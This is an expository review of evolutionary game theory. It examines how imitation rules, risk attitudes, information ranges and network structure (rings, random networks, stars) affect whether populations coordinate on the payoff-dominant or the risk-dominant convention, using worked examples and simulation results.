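Death-birth and pairwise comparison both involve copying a neighbour, but only death-birth helps P. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) traces the difference to whether the players competing to spread their strategies also play each other. These competitors play each other under birth-death but tend not to under death-birth.

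When players copy neighbours, those who use the same strategy end up next to each other. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated how strong this clustering is on a sparse network under weak selection. If we leave out one of each player's d partners, a P-player has on average one more P-playing partner among the remaining d − 1 than an R-player has. If half the population plays each strategy, each player has on average d/2 partners of its own kind among those d − 1, and d/2 − 1 of the other kind.

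Under death-birth, the player who is revising compares two of its neighbours, one playing P and one playing R. The partner left out of the count is the revising player, whom both neighbours have in common and who is equally likely to play either strategy. Each neighbour therefore has (d + 1)/2 partners of its own kind and (d − 1)/2 of the other, and the ratio of these numbers is σ. In pairwise comparison, the P-player and the R-player are looking at each other. The partner left out is then of the other kind for both, so each has exactly d/2 partners of each kind. In the running example with four partners, they earn:

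| comparison | P-player | R-player |
|---|---|---|
| two neighbours of the revising player | 2.50 | 2.35 |
| two players who are each other's partners | 2.00 | 2.20 |

The second row describes a border on the narrowest ring, where the R-player earns more whenever R is risk-dominant. Proportional imitators also compare themselves with a single partner, which is probably why sparse networks did not help P in Raducha and San Miguel's simulations of that rule. The theory does not prove this, because it assumes weak selection and their simulations did not use it.

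Under imitation updating, a player compares its neighbours with each other and with itself, so σ lies between the values for the other two rules.

Imitation helps P in the versions of the rules where the competition is among neighbours of the same player, whether birth or death comes first. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also considers versions in which low earners are more likely to lose their strategies. If a random player spreads its strategy to a neighbour, and lower-earning neighbours are more likely to be replaced, P gets the same help as under death-birth. If low earners anywhere in the population are more likely to be replaced, and the replaced player takes a random neighbour's strategy, P gets no help.

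That competition does not help P if the neighbours have no other partners. On a star, the central player is partnered with everyone else, and the others are partnered only with the central player. Tarnita and colleagues found that σ is 1 on a star under death-birth, for any population of at least three, although the average number of partners is close to two. On a large ring, where each player has two partners, σ is 3. When the central player of a star revises, the neighbours it compares have all just played only against it, so no P-player among them can have earned more by having more P-playing partners.

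P also loses its advantage if players copy people who are not their partners. Suppose each player in the running example has four partners but copies from those partners and four other people. Tarnita and colleagues' formula then gives σ = 36/28, or about 1.29, under death-birth. This is below the required 4/3, so selection favours R. If players copy only people they never play with, σ is 1.

### How far the tipping point moves

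The starting mix matters on these networks too. Ohtsuki and Nowak found that, under weak selection, a large network behaves like a well-mixed population playing a slightly different game. The network adds an amount g to what a P-player earns against an R-player and subtracts the same amount from what the R-player earns. Under death-birth,

g = [(d + 1)(1 − r) − t] / [(d + 1)(d − 2)].

The tipping point becomes (r − g)/(1 + r − t). The running example has the following tipping points, compared with 54% in a well-mixed population:

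| partners per player | death-birth | imitation updating | birth-death or pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 46% | 62% |
| 4 | 45% | 49% | 58% |
| 7 | 50% | 51% | 55% |
| 20 | 53% | 53% | 54% |

Under birth-death and pairwise comparison, sparse networks make it harder for P to take over. For these rules g is (1 − r − t)/(d − 2), which is negative whenever R is risk-dominant. The network therefore has an effect even when σ is 1. A σ of 1 means only that the network does not change which strategy has the larger range of starting points.

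*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) extends this equation to networks made up of communities. Everyone in a community has the same number of partners, but this number differs between communities, which have few links between them. The paper uses Ohtsuki and Nowak's example, in which two R-players earn 2 each, an R-player earns 1 from a P-player, and P-players earn a from each other and nothing from R-players. In a well-mixed population, the larger range of starting points leads to P only if a exceeds 3. Under death-birth updating, this threshold falls to 2.5 when everyone has three partners and 2.67 when everyone has five.

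If half the players belong to communities where each player has three partners and half to communities where each has five, Cassese's rule averages the two thresholds, which gives 2.58. Numerical checks indicated that meeting this average is sufficient. The full equation gives a threshold of 2.56 because it puts more weight on sparse communities.

However, the equation weights communities only by size, although denser communities respond faster because their players have larger payoff totals. Allowing for this raises the threshold to about 2.62, so the simple average is only an approximation. The equation also tracks a single share of P-players for the whole network, but communities with few links between them could settle on different conventions. It is still reasonable to conclude that P's advantage does not require everyone to have the same number of partners. Nowak and colleagues describe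 simulations that support this, in which the average degree can replace d as long as degrees do not vary too much.

### Why σ does not explain imitate-the-best

These effects are much smaller than those in simulations of imitate-the-best. In the running example, death-birth favours P only when each player has fewer than seven partners, while the simulations imply that imitate-the-best still reaches P with 100 partners, and perhaps more.

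The theorem behind σ does not cover imitate-the-best, because it requires the probability of each change to vary smoothly as w rises from zero. Under imitate-the-best, that probability jumps, because everyone has the same fitness when w is zero, but the highest earner has the highest fitness for any larger w, however small. Everyone who sees that player then copies them, so the rule has no weak form.

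*Evolutionary game theory* compares models and similarly concludes that results for strong and weak selection are not comparable and that weak selection removes much of the influence of population structure.

When w is small, the probability of copying P depends almost entirely on how many neighbours play P and on the difference between the average earnings of the P-playing and R-playing neighbours. A single P-player with an unusually high payoff matters only because it raises the average. Only clustering then helps P, and it gives a player about one extra partner who plays the same convention, however many partners the player has. Under imitate-the-best, P also benefits from the wide spread of P-players' earnings, which is far more effective in a sparse network.

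### The best earner or the best average

Whether players copy the strategy with the top result or the one with the best average also matters when they respond strongly to payoffs. In Weidenholzer's three-player example, the highest earner copied the strategy with the better average and gave up their own because another player had done badly with it.

P, too, gives excellent results to some players and poor ones to others. To see how much this matters, consider a player with eight partners in a random network, four playing P and four playing R. Each of those partners has seven others, who play P or R with equal probability. The player looks at all eight partners and itself, and keeps its strategy if there is a tie. With the payoffs of the running example, the probabilities of switching are:

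| rule | an R-player switches to P | a P-player switches to R |
|---|---|---|
| copy the best earner | 38% | 7% |
| copy the better average | 7% | 39% |

Both kinds of imitator see the same nine players and the same payoffs, and both respond to even the smallest difference, so looking at several neighbours at once cannot by itself explain P's success. If players compare averages, a wide view makes R's higher average payoff easier to notice. This calculation covers only the first revision from an even random start, before any clusters form, so it does not predict where the population ends up.

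Averaging does not always favour R. Chen, Chow and Wu found that P can do well under averaging on the narrowest ring, and it can also do well in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model of random pairs. In both cases, the average that helps P covers only one or two people. As the comparison includes more people, averaging tends to restore the result for a well-mixed population.

### Judging a neighbour by one good interaction

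Cui (2014), in *More neighbors, more efficiency*, studied a rule that gives even more weight to good outcomes. A player counts a neighbour as better performing if any one of the neighbour's interactions earned a higher payoff than the player's own average per interaction. Players imitate better-performing neighbours and occasionally make mistakes. Cui found conditions under which a population on any fixed network selects P in the long run. The main condition is that every player has enough neighbours.

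This is the opposite of what happens under imitate-the-best, where adding partners eventually brings back R. The payoffs of the running example suggest why. Suppose everyone plays R and earns 0.7 per interaction. If two neighbours switch to P by mistake, they each earn 1 from their interaction, and every R-player linked to either of them now has a better-performing neighbour who plays P. This holds regardless of how many other partners the two P-players have or how little they earn with them. Under imitate-the-best, the same two players would each earn a total of 1, which is less than the 0.7d earned by a typical R-player with d partners once everyone has at least two partners.

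Leaving P becomes harder as neighbourhoods grow. An R-player never gets more than 0.7 from an interaction, so a P-player can see an R-player doing better only when its own average payoff is below 0.7. This takes at least two R-playing partners out of 4, or seven out of 20. Larger neighbourhoods do not, however, require a larger group to start a P convention.

P's success under this rule depends on players comparing a neighbour's best single result with their own average. This is an unusual way to judge success, and it can lead players to copy someone who earns much less than they do. Players must also see the payoff from each of their neighbours' interactions. People might judge a colleague this way if they saw the colleague's best-known project, but not if they could see only total income.

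### Players who like risk

Giving extra weight to good outcomes can also help P when nobody imitates. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, studied a well-mixed population of best responders who care about risk as well as average payoff. They value an uncertain payoff X at

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

where E denotes the average over the possible partners. A positive β gives more weight to high payoffs and describes risk-seeking players. A negative β gives more weight to low payoffs and describes risk-averse ones. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average.

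Suppose half the population plays P in the running example. A risk-neutral player values P at 0.50 and R at 0.55. With β = 1, the values are 0.62 and 0.56, so the player prefers P. The tipping point falls as players become more risk-seeking:

| β | share of P-players above which P is the better choice |
|---|---|
| −1 | 62% |
| 0 | 54% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 37% |

Mohammadi and colleagues count mistakes in the usual way, so P becomes the long-run equilibrium in a large population once the tipping point is below one half. In the running example, this happens when β exceeds about 0.44. The result also holds under logit choice, a rule in which players are less likely to make mistakes that reduce their payoff more. Sufficiently risk-averse players choose R, which here has the better worst case. The required β depends on the payoff units, so doubling every payoff halves it.

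For small β, the value of a strategy is approximately its average payoff plus β/2 times the variance. If half the population plays P, the variance is 0.25 for P and 0.0225 for R. Risk-seeking players therefore add much more to P's value than to R's, and the difference can outweigh R's higher average payoff. If β is very large, a player values each strategy at almost its highest possible payoff, which is 1 for P and 0.7 for R. Copying the best earner also favours P because its payoffs vary more.

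Copying the best earner and risk-seeking best response differ, however, in how they lead a population to P. A risk-seeking best responder knows the payoff table and can value the chance of earning 1 even if nobody currently earns it. An imitator must see someone who has earned a high payoff. When everyone plays everyone, copying the best earner therefore gives P no advantage, while risk-seeking still does.

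Risk-seeking players also don't leave all-R as quickly as imitators with small neighbourhoods can. With β = 2 and 100 players, leaving all-R takes 38 mistakes at about the same time, and the number grows with the population. For imitators on a ring with two partners on each side, four adjacent mistakes are enough at any population size.

People who imitate high earners do not necessarily like risk. They may copy a lucky neighbour only because they do not know how that neighbour's payoff came about. Researchers would therefore need separate evidence to show whether people are risk-seeking and whom they copy.

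The advantage from risk-seeking can also fail if players differ in their attitudes to risk. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) models a population of two groups with different values of β. In its example, two P-players earn 4 each when they meet, and two R-players earn 2 each. In a mixed pair, the R-player earns 3 and the P-player earns nothing. Risk-seeking players with β = 2 make up 30% of the population, and the rest are risk-averse with β = −0.5. The risk-seeking players choose P if more than 2% of the population does, and the risk-averse players only if more than 88% does.

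The population can therefore remain divided, with 30% playing P. The average payoff in this state is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 everyone would earn if all played R and less than half of the 4 they would earn if all played P. For some combinations of group sizes and risk attitudes, such a divided state is the only long-run equilibrium.

Mohammadi and colleagues also considered a planner who can make some players more risk-seeking. P becomes the long-run equilibrium only if the planner changes enough players and changes them by a large enough amount. Making too few players extremely risk-seeking fails, as does making nearly everyone only slightly more so. As the share of changed players rises, the population may become divided before it selects P.

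## When players can see further than they interact

On the narrowest ring, the middle player in a block of three P-players earns the maximum, but the R-players beside the block cannot see that player. Wider neighbourhoods bring the successful player into view, but they also add partners, and in some games they have to be very wide before P can spread. *Contagion and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2008) instead leaves the interaction neighbourhoods unchanged and lets players observe the choices and earnings of some people they never meet. On a ring, this means that the information range m is larger than the interaction range k.

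With k = 1, one extra step of sight is enough. In the running example (r = 0.7, t = 0.4), the middle player in a block of three P-players earns 2.0. With m = 2, the R-player at each edge sees this and copies P. The next R-player along is three places from the middle and keeps R for one more round, by which time the block looks like this:

```
plays    R     P     P     P     P     P     R
earns   1.1   1.0   2.0   2.0   2.0   1.0   1.1
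```

The frozen mixture of P and R blocks therefore disappears. If everyone revises in every round, P spreads from three adjacent P-players to a whole ring of 100 in 49 rounds, and nearly every random start contains such a group.

Seeing further also changes the long run. With m = 1, two adjacent mistakes were enough to start the move from all-P to all-R. With m = 2, any three neighbours who keep P restore the convention, so leaving all-P takes at least 34 mistakes in a population of 100, while leaving all-R still takes only three.

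### A block that no R-player can outearn

The argument works for any k. In a block of 2k + 1 P-players, the centre player has 2k partners, all playing P, and earns 2k. No R-player earns as much, because each meeting gives it only r or t, both below 1. Everyone in the block is within k places of the centre, sees it and keeps P. The R-player next to the block is k + 1 places from the centre, so it sees the centre too if m is larger than k. If everyone revises at once, the block grows by m − k players on each side per round.

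This argument doesn't depend on how much better P is or how risky it is. When players saw only their partners, a game with r = 0.99 required k to be at least 51, and the proof covered only populations above 10,404. With k = 1 and m = 2, ten players are enough. Seeing further also removes the isolated R-players who could survive when t was larger than r. In the earlier example with k = 2, r = 0.4 and t = 0.8, a lone R-player earned 3.2 and saw no P-player earning more than 3. With m = 3, the same player sees a P-player earning 4.

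Reaching all-P from any state takes at most 2k + 1 mistakes. Leaving it takes at least one mistake in every stretch of 2k + 1 players, or N/(2k + 1) in total. All-P is therefore the only long-run equilibrium if

N > (2k + 1)².

This means more than 9 players for k = 1, more than 25 for k = 2 and more than 441 for k = 10. If players see further than k + 1 places, P spreads faster, but neither count changes.

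The condition cannot be relaxed for every game. An example is the stag hunt with nine players, k = 1, and r and t both equal to 2/3. If every third player switches from P to R, the R-players earn 1.33 each and no P-player earns more than 1, so R takes over after three mistakes. Leaving all-R also takes three mistakes, so both conventions are long-run equilibria.

Weidenholzer compares the spread of P here with the spread of R among best responders, since each can take over a large ring from a small group. P needs a group about twice as large, 2k + 1 players rather than k. At k = 10, 21 adjacent players would have to make mistakes in the same round, which is too rare to expect in any real population. In practice, seeing further should matter most where people have few partners or where a cluster of P-players already exists.

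Seeing more people can help P when imitators copy the best earner, because they need only one good example and a wider view makes it easier to find one. But it reduced P's advantage under death-birth updating with weak selection, where imitation depends on average earnings.

The result also depends on P-players earning more from each other than any other player can earn. In a prisoner's dilemma, an egoist earns more against an altruist than another altruist would, so the highest earner a player can see may well be an egoist. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) describes an earlier lattice study of a continuous version of that game, in which cooperation could not last once the interaction and learning neighbourhoods differed enough in size.

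### Networks of any shape

A neighbourhood is a player together with all of that player's partners. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer showed that all-P is the only long-run equilibrium on a general network if two conditions hold. First, players must see beyond their partners, for instance to their partners' partners. Second, the network must contain more non-overlapping neighbourhoods than there are players in its smallest neighbourhood. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this was still the only selection result in the area for general networks.

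The first half of the proof shows how P spreads. Suppose everyone plays R and the members of the smallest neighbourhood all switch to P by mistake. The player at its centre now meets only P-players and earns 1 per meeting, the most anyone can earn. The centre's partners see this and keep P, and their other partners see it too and copy P. Each of the centre's partners then meets only P-players and earns 1 per meeting, which their partners' partners can see. Repeating these steps spreads P through any connected network.

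If players have different numbers of partners, the comparison has to use earnings per meeting. In the running example, an R-player with four R-playing partners would earn 2.8 in total, more than the 2 earned by a centre with two partners.

P is hard to remove because it spreads back from any neighbourhood that mistakes leave untouched, where the player at the centre still earns 1 per meeting. Ending the convention therefore takes at least one mistake in every non-overlapping neighbourhood. If there are more of these neighbourhoods than there are players in the smallest neighbourhood, leaving all-P takes more mistakes than reaching it.

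This condition is harder to meet when players have more partners. Suppose 1,000 players each have d partners. Any neighbourhood overlaps with at most d² others, so the network contains at least 1,000/(d² + 1) neighbourhoods that do not overlap. This guarantees the condition for up to 9 partners, however the links are arranged. With 31 or more partners the condition always fails, because each neighbourhood contains at least 32 players and at most 31 neighbourhoods can fit without overlapping. With 10 to 30 partners, the result depends on how the links are arranged, and a ring satisfies the condition for up to 30.

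Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer summarise the second condition as requiring that interactions are not "too global". A complete network fails it because everyone belongs to a single neighbourhood. A star also fails it, even though only the middle player has more than one partner. In a star of nine players, eight deal only with the ninth, but everyone can see everyone, as a partner or a partner's partner. In the running example, if the middle player switches from P to R by mistake, that player earns 0.4 per meeting and the others earn nothing, so all nine end at R. Leaving all-R takes two mistakes, by the middle player and one other. R is therefore the only long-run equilibrium, despite perfect information.

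Adding a layer to the star, with the same nine players, reverses the result. The middle player now interacts with four others, each of whom also interacts with one of the remaining four. The branches end in four separate pairs, and each pair is a neighbourhood of two. Two mistakes are enough to start P, but ending it takes at least four.

Two related studies support the emphasis on small neighbourhoods and tight clusters. In *The dynamics of norms and conventions under local interactions and imitation*, Ille (2014) placed imitators on a two-dimensional lattice and found that R becomes more likely as players interact with more people. In *Imitation and Efficient Contagion*, Boyer and Jonard (2010) studied infinite networks in which everyone has the same number of partners. They found that the spread of P in a coordination game depends mainly on how cohesive the initial cluster is.

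### Meeting anyone but observing only a few

People also commonly interact more widely than they observe. Those who trade online, for example, deal with strangers but hear about results only from friends. Khan (2014), in *Coordination under global random interaction and local imitation*, combined Robson and Vega-Redondo's random pairing with a fixed network of observation. After each round, everyone copies the highest earner among the people they observe, including themselves.

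All-P is always a long-run equilibrium in this model. If two players switch from R to P and happen to meet, they earn 1 each and their observers copy them. With further lucky pairings, P can spread through the whole network. But R can be a long-run equilibrium too, if some players see very little. In an example from Khan's 2013 working paper, ten players stand in a line and observe only the people beside them. Everyone plays P until players 2 and 3 switch to R by mistake:

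```
player    1     2     3     4     5     6
plays     P     R     R     P     P     P
meets     2     1     4     3     6     5
earns     0    0.4   0.4    0     1     1
```

Player 1 sees only player 2, who earned more, and copies R. Player 4 sees player 5 earning 1 and keeps P. If players 4 and 5 both meet R-players in the next round, player 4 no longer sees anyone earning 1 and switches to R. With enough luck of this kind, R takes over the line, so two mistakes are enough in either direction.

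Khan proved that in any game of this type, with a population of at least six, P is the only long-run equilibrium if everyone observes at least four others. If two players err when everyone else plays P, at most four players earn less than 1: the two who erred and the two they met. Anyone who observes four others sees at least five players, counting themselves, so at least one of those is a P-player earning 1.

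The requirement of four is close to the minimum. Khan gives a network of twelve players in which four observe only three others and the other eight observe four, and two mistakes can still lead to R. The network can grow without adding more players who observe only three, so in theory even a tiny share of poorly informed players can matter.

P is also the only long-run equilibrium if everyone observes the same number of others, however small. We can see why by joining the ends of the line in the drawing. Player 1 would then also see player 10 earning 1, and so would keep P.

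Both changes need lucky meetings as well as mistakes, but these results are based only on the number of mistakes. In a population of 1,000, two given P-players meet in a particular round with probability 1/999, and the two mixed pairs in the drawing would form with probability of about one in a million. The number of mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how long either change would take in a large population.

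Cui and Wang (2016), in *Collaboration in networks with randomly chosen agents*, study even rarer meetings. In each period, a small share of the population plays a game in which the lowest effort determines the result. Players copy the most successful choice that they or their neighbours have made. In the long run, everyone chooses the highest effort if each player has enough neighbours to learn from.

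In *Matching, Imitation, and Coordination in Networks* (Cui, 2018), pairs can stay together from one round to the next. A player who sees a neighbour earning more may copy that neighbour, leave the current partner, or both. Only players without partners enter the next random matching. Two P-players who meet earn the maximum payoff and have no reason to separate, which makes P more stable than it is when pairs change every round.

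P is then the only long-run equilibrium for six or more players, provided that the observation network has no bottleneck between groups. Cui's exact condition is that, however the players are split into two groups, each group of two or more has at least two members with links to the other group. A ring meets this condition, but a line does not.

A bottleneck can stop P from spreading because the one P-player whom the R-players can see may be paired with an R-player and earn nothing. That P-player would like to leave, but if all the other pairs stay together, the two who separate have no one else to pair with and are matched again. On a long line, P still wins if mistakes about partnerships are much more common than mistakes about strategies. If both are equally common, R wins.

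### When one low effort spoils the result

Some group projects are only as good as their weakest part, as when one faulty subroutine makes a whole program fail. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*, studied such minimum-effort games on networks. Each player chooses an effort level and earns

lowest effort among the player and all partners − δ × own effort,

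where δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the cost of effort. With two effort levels one unit apart and a single partner, this is a stag hunt with r and t both equal to δ. With several partners, however, it is less forgiving than the games above, because one low effort spoils the result for everyone linked to that player.

In the minimum-effort game, if imitators see only their partners, the lowest effort is the only long-run equilibrium on every network. A player who slips to a lower effort than all their partners lowers every partner's payoff but puts in less effort than they do. The player then sees nobody earning more, so they never go back. Low effort can therefore spread one mistake at a time, whereas a player who raises their effort alone just earns less. On a ring with wide enough neighbourhoods, a P-player can have one R-playing partner and still earn more than R-players do, but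 in the minimum-effort game no neighbourhood is wide enough to give high-effort players the same protection.

Seeing further again helps high effort spread, because low-effort players can now see successful high-effort players whose payoffs they have not reduced. Everyone ends up at the highest effort if the number of non-overlapping neighbourhoods exceeds the size of the smallest neighbourhood, and at the lowest effort if it is smaller. If the two numbers are equal, every effort level is a long-run equilibrium. This comparison settles the outcome for every network, whereas the corresponding condition for coordination games is only sufficient.

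Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer apply it to a firm of 13 people with a board of five and two work groups of six. Four board members also belong to a work group. The firm has two non-overlapping neighbourhoods, and its smallest neighbourhood, the board, has five members, so low effort prevails. Splitting the staff into four work groups of three, each with one member on the board, gives four non-overlapping neighbourhoods and a smallest size of three, so high effort prevails.

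Both results hold for imitate-the-best. The first also holds for ordinary proportional imitation, but the second requires players to keep any strategy they have seen earn the top payoff. An ordinary proportional imitator playing high effort might abandon it to copy a low-effort partner who earned more.

### How much people can see

Weidenholzer defends imitation on the ground that people usually have a good idea of their neighbours' earnings or status. Knowing this about a partner's partners is harder. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer suggest that people who work together also talk about their other colleagues, and that firms publicise success through benchmarking and employee-of-the-month awards. They treat payoffs as visible performance rather than wages, which people often keep private. These examples make it plausible that people in an organisation can see the payoffs of colleagues they do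 not interact with, but they do not measure how much people know.

Imitators also need to know what the successful person did. If a researcher hears that a co-author's colleague finishes papers quickly but doesn't learn which text editor the colleague uses, the information doesn't help the researcher choose between P and R.

In the minimum-effort model, however, players who always see their partners need only some chance of seeing further. The same holds for the ring with k = 1. If an R-player at a border sees one place beyond its partners in only one round in ten, P advances at that border about once every ten rounds. P does not retreat in between, because the outermost P-player always sees a partner earning 2. P would then need roughly 500 rounds, instead of 49, to take over a ring of 100 players.

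Players who see only strategies cannot see who is doing well and copy them. If they know the payoff table, they can choose a best response, but that depends only on the choices of the people they interact with. However far they see, k adjacent R-players are therefore still enough to spread R around the ring. In the minimum-effort game, a single low-effort player is enough to spread low effort through any connected network of best responders. A player who knew the table could also work out what others earn, but would need to see the strategies of everyone those others interact with. The player at the centre of a block of 2k + 1 P-players would then have to see 2k + 1 places away instead of k + 1.

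Players who know only their own past payoffs can still reach P if they give enough weight to their best experiences. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) models players who are drawn to strategies that gave them high payoffs in the past. When the weight on the highest payoff is above a certain threshold, more starting points lead to everyone favouring P than to everyone favouring R. If players also forget quickly and choose imprecisely, they all come to favour P wherever they start. But players who have never met another P-player have no payoff from coordinating on P to remember, whereas imitators who see far enough can observe that payoff among players they don't interact with.

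## Do the ring and the random network disagree?

P wins on the ring once players have enough partners, but on random networks it wins only while they have few enough. Raducha and San Miguel call these effects "exactly opposite" and conclude that a more complex network reverses the relation between the number of partners and the success of P.

The ring result that Raducha and San Miguel refer to comes from Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer's 2006 paper. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise that paper as "a larger radius favoring risk-dominance", which is much the same as what happened on random networks. On the ring, P wins when neighbourhoods are wider than the two nearest players but far from complete, and each summary describes one of these two limits. Raducha and San Miguel mention the ring's upper limit, but they compare its lower limit with the upper limit on random networks.

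### What differs besides the network

| | ring proofs | random-network simulations |
|---|---|---|
| question | which convention lasts over a very long run | where a population ends up from a half-and-half start |
| mistakes | rare | none |
| revising | many players may revise at once | one player at a time |
| partners per player | from 2 upwards | mainly from 8 upwards |
| mixed states | stops on the way to a convention | final outcomes |

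When each player has two partners, the ring and the random network are the same. The outcomes, a frozen mixture in one study and R in the other, therefore differ because the ring proof assumes that players make rare mistakes.

The range of degrees matters more. In the running example (r = 0.7, t = 0.4), P begins to win on the ring at k = 2, or four partners. The main comparison in Raducha and San Miguel starts at eight partners, which is already above the ring's lower limit. For sparser networks, they state without showing the data that populations either reached P or did not coordinate.

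Above the ring's lower limit, mistakes and timing don't explain the contrast between the ring and the random network. A half-and-half start on a large ring with k = 2 almost always contains four adjacent P-players. In the running example, P spreads from those four without mistakes, whether players revise together or one at a time.

The effect of clustering is harder to separate from that of the number of partners. The clustering coefficient is the chance that two partners of the same player are also each other's partners. On a ring it is zero at k = 1, one half at k = 2 and 0.6 at k = 3. In a random network of 1,000 players with four partners each, it is below 1%. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 on the ring gives players more partners, lets them see further along the ring and makes their neighbourhoods overlap, all at once. The proofs don't show which of these changes are necessary for P.

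### A middle range on both networks

The two sets of results look much less opposed when they cover the same game and population size. The table uses the game with S = −3, which has r = 0.75 and t = 0.5, and 1,000 players:

| partners per player | ring, long run | random network, half-and-half start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R | frozen mix |
| 4 | exactly at the threshold | P |
| 6 to 30 | P | P up to about 20, then P in some runs |
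| 32 to 100 | outside the proof | P in some runs up to about 55, then R or a frozen mix |
| 999 | R | R |

In this game, P wins on both networks when players have 6 to about 20 partners. It fails on both when players have only two partners or when everyone plays everyone.

Both lower limits come from the requirement that players have more than 1/(1 − r) partners. The middle range also explains why researchers could report opposite effects of adding partners. Adding them helps P when a study starts with very few, but mostly hurts P when it starts with eight.

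The upper limits on the number of partners are less well understood. On the ring, the proof stops at 30 partners, and P may keep winning beyond that. On random networks, the upper limit comes from runs without mistakes, so it does not show which convention would last if players occasionally made them. None of these studies tested both networks with the same game, start, timing and mistakes across the whole range of degrees.

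The two networks give different results in riskier games. At S = −4, where r = 0.8 and t = 0.6, imitators on random networks did not settle on P at any degree. On a ring of 1,000 players, P is still the only long-run equilibrium when each player has 6 to 30 partners.

Mistakes cannot account for this difference. With k = 3, if 1,000 players start half on P and half on R, the ring almost certainly contains six adjacent P-players. The two in the middle each earn at least 5, while no R-player can earn more than 4.8. P therefore spreads from this block to the whole ring without any mistakes.

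### Why one cluster is enough on a ring

The results for the ring and the random network probably differ because of what a single cluster of P-players can do in each. The following argument is not in the published studies, but it relies only on the payoffs and the copying rule.

Take the running example with four partners per player, and let everyone play R except for one small cluster. On the ring, four adjacent P-players are enough for P to take over. In a sparse random network, suppose that one player and all four of that player's partners play P:

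| player | earns |
|---|---|
| the P-player at the centre | 4.0 |
| each of the centre's partners | 1.0 |
| an R-player next to the cluster | 0.4 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.5 |

The centre's partners see the centre earning 4 and keep P. The R-players next to them see only P-players who earn 1, so they keep R, and the cluster stops growing.

A bigger cluster doesn't help in the random network. If everyone within two or three steps of the centre plays P, the outermost P-players still have only one P-playing partner each and earn 1. An R-player next to one of them earns t + (d − 1)r, which exceeds 1 whenever R is risk-dominant. On a ring, by contrast, a player just inside the edge of a block has most of their partners in the block, and the R-player outside can see them.

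The argument requires that the links around the cluster form no short loops, which is nearly true in a large, sparse random network. By this argument, P can win in such a network only if P-players are common throughout it at the start, whereas on the ring one suitable cluster anywhere is enough.

It also suggests that population size should matter on the ring, because each additional stretch is another place where a suitable cluster might occur, but not on a random network. This fits the simulations by Raducha and San Miguel, in which population size hardly mattered except in dense networks.

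### The 1.12 million ring simulations

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested population size and several other features in 1,118,149 simulations of imitate-the-best on a ring. All of them used r = 0.7 and t = 0.5. Each lasted 200,000 rounds and started with every player equally likely to play P or R. The program drew the remaining settings at random for each run:

| setting | values |
|---|---|
| players | 20 to 60 |
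| interaction range k | from 1 to everyone |
| information range m | from 1 to everyone |
| partners actually met in a round | all of them in half of the runs; a random selection in the others |
| chance that a player chooses at random | 1% to 10% per round |
| chance that a player does not revise | zero, or up to 10% |
| ties | keep P, or choose at random |

Players compared average earnings per meeting. The main measure, called P's share here, was the time a population spent at all-P as a percentage of its time at either all-P or all-R. It excludes rounds in which both strategies were present. Such rounds were common because, with 60 players and the highest rate of random choice, at least one player departs from the rule in about 95% of rounds.

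P's share was about 56% overall, but it varied widely with the settings:

| condition | all runs: met / not met | every partner met each round | only some partners met |
|---|---|---|---|
| players see further than they interact (m > k) | 74.7% / 39.0% | 63.9% / 26.4% | 85.5% / 51.7% |
| population is large for its neighbourhoods (N > (2k + 1)²) | 93.6% / 51.3% | 93.0% / 38.1% | 94.4% / 64.6% |
| both | 99.2% / 51.1% | 98.3% / 38.1% | 100% / 64.3% |

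The result in the last row agrees with the theory of wider information, which predicts P when both conditions hold.

The main finding was that more interaction reduced coordination on P. In a regression on all the runs, one more partner on each side lowered the ratio of time at all-P to time at all-R by about 17%. Meeting all of one's partners in a round instead of half lowered it by more than 80%. Each extra player raised the ratio by about 2%, and each extra step of sight by about 8%.

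These results do not contradict the ring's lower limit, because the simulations hardly test it. With r = 0.7, the limit is k = 2. Fewer than 6% of runs had k = 1, and in nearly all of those the players could see beyond their partners, which removes the limit. In a typical run, players had about half the population as potential partners. The effect of a wider interaction range in this sample therefore comes almost entirely from approaching the ring's upper limit, and it has the same direction as on random networks.

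The two most striking comparisons also need care. With at most 60 players, a population counts as large for its neighbourhoods only if k is 3 or less. In about 92% of the runs that met this condition, players also saw further than they interacted. The published averages imply that P's share was only about a third in the other 8% of these runs, so the 93.6% figure is mostly due to the combination of narrow interaction and wide sight.

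Similarly, the 39.0% for runs without wider information is not an estimate for players who see exactly their own partners, because in about nine out of ten of those runs players saw fewer people than they could meet. That is harder for P than the situation in the ring proofs or on the random networks.

Less frequent meetings probably help because, as with random pairing, luck has more influence on players' average payoffs, so imitators are more likely to see and copy a lucky P-player.

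Under other rules, infrequent meetings can hurt P. *Evolutionary game theory* describes a well-mixed population in which random pairs play between updates, and a player's chance of being copied is proportional to their total earnings. In a stag hunt, P needed a larger starting share when fewer pairs played before each update. With only one pair per update, R won from almost any start. If both partners use the same strategy, that strategy is copied whatever they earn. Payoffs therefore matter only when a P-player meets an R-player, and the R-player earns more from that meeting.

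### Starting states, ties and timing

The starting state still affected the results after 200,000 rounds. P's share was 74.0% when more than half of the players happened to start with P, and 37.1% when more than half started with R. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues repeated the regressions with the starting share included, the effects of interaction range, meeting frequency, information and population size all kept their direction.

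They also ran each simulation again from the same start but without mistakes. The population reached all-P in 55.1% of these runs and all-R in 44.8%. The other 881 runs reached neither. Settling took an average of 261 rounds for P and 474 for R, far fewer than the full 200,000.

Even after accounting for which convention a mistake-free run reached, a wider interaction range and more frequent meetings still had negative effects. The benefit of a larger population disappeared, except where players saw further than they interacted. Population size therefore seems to help P mainly while the population first settles, as one would expect if a larger ring were more likely to start with a suitable cluster.

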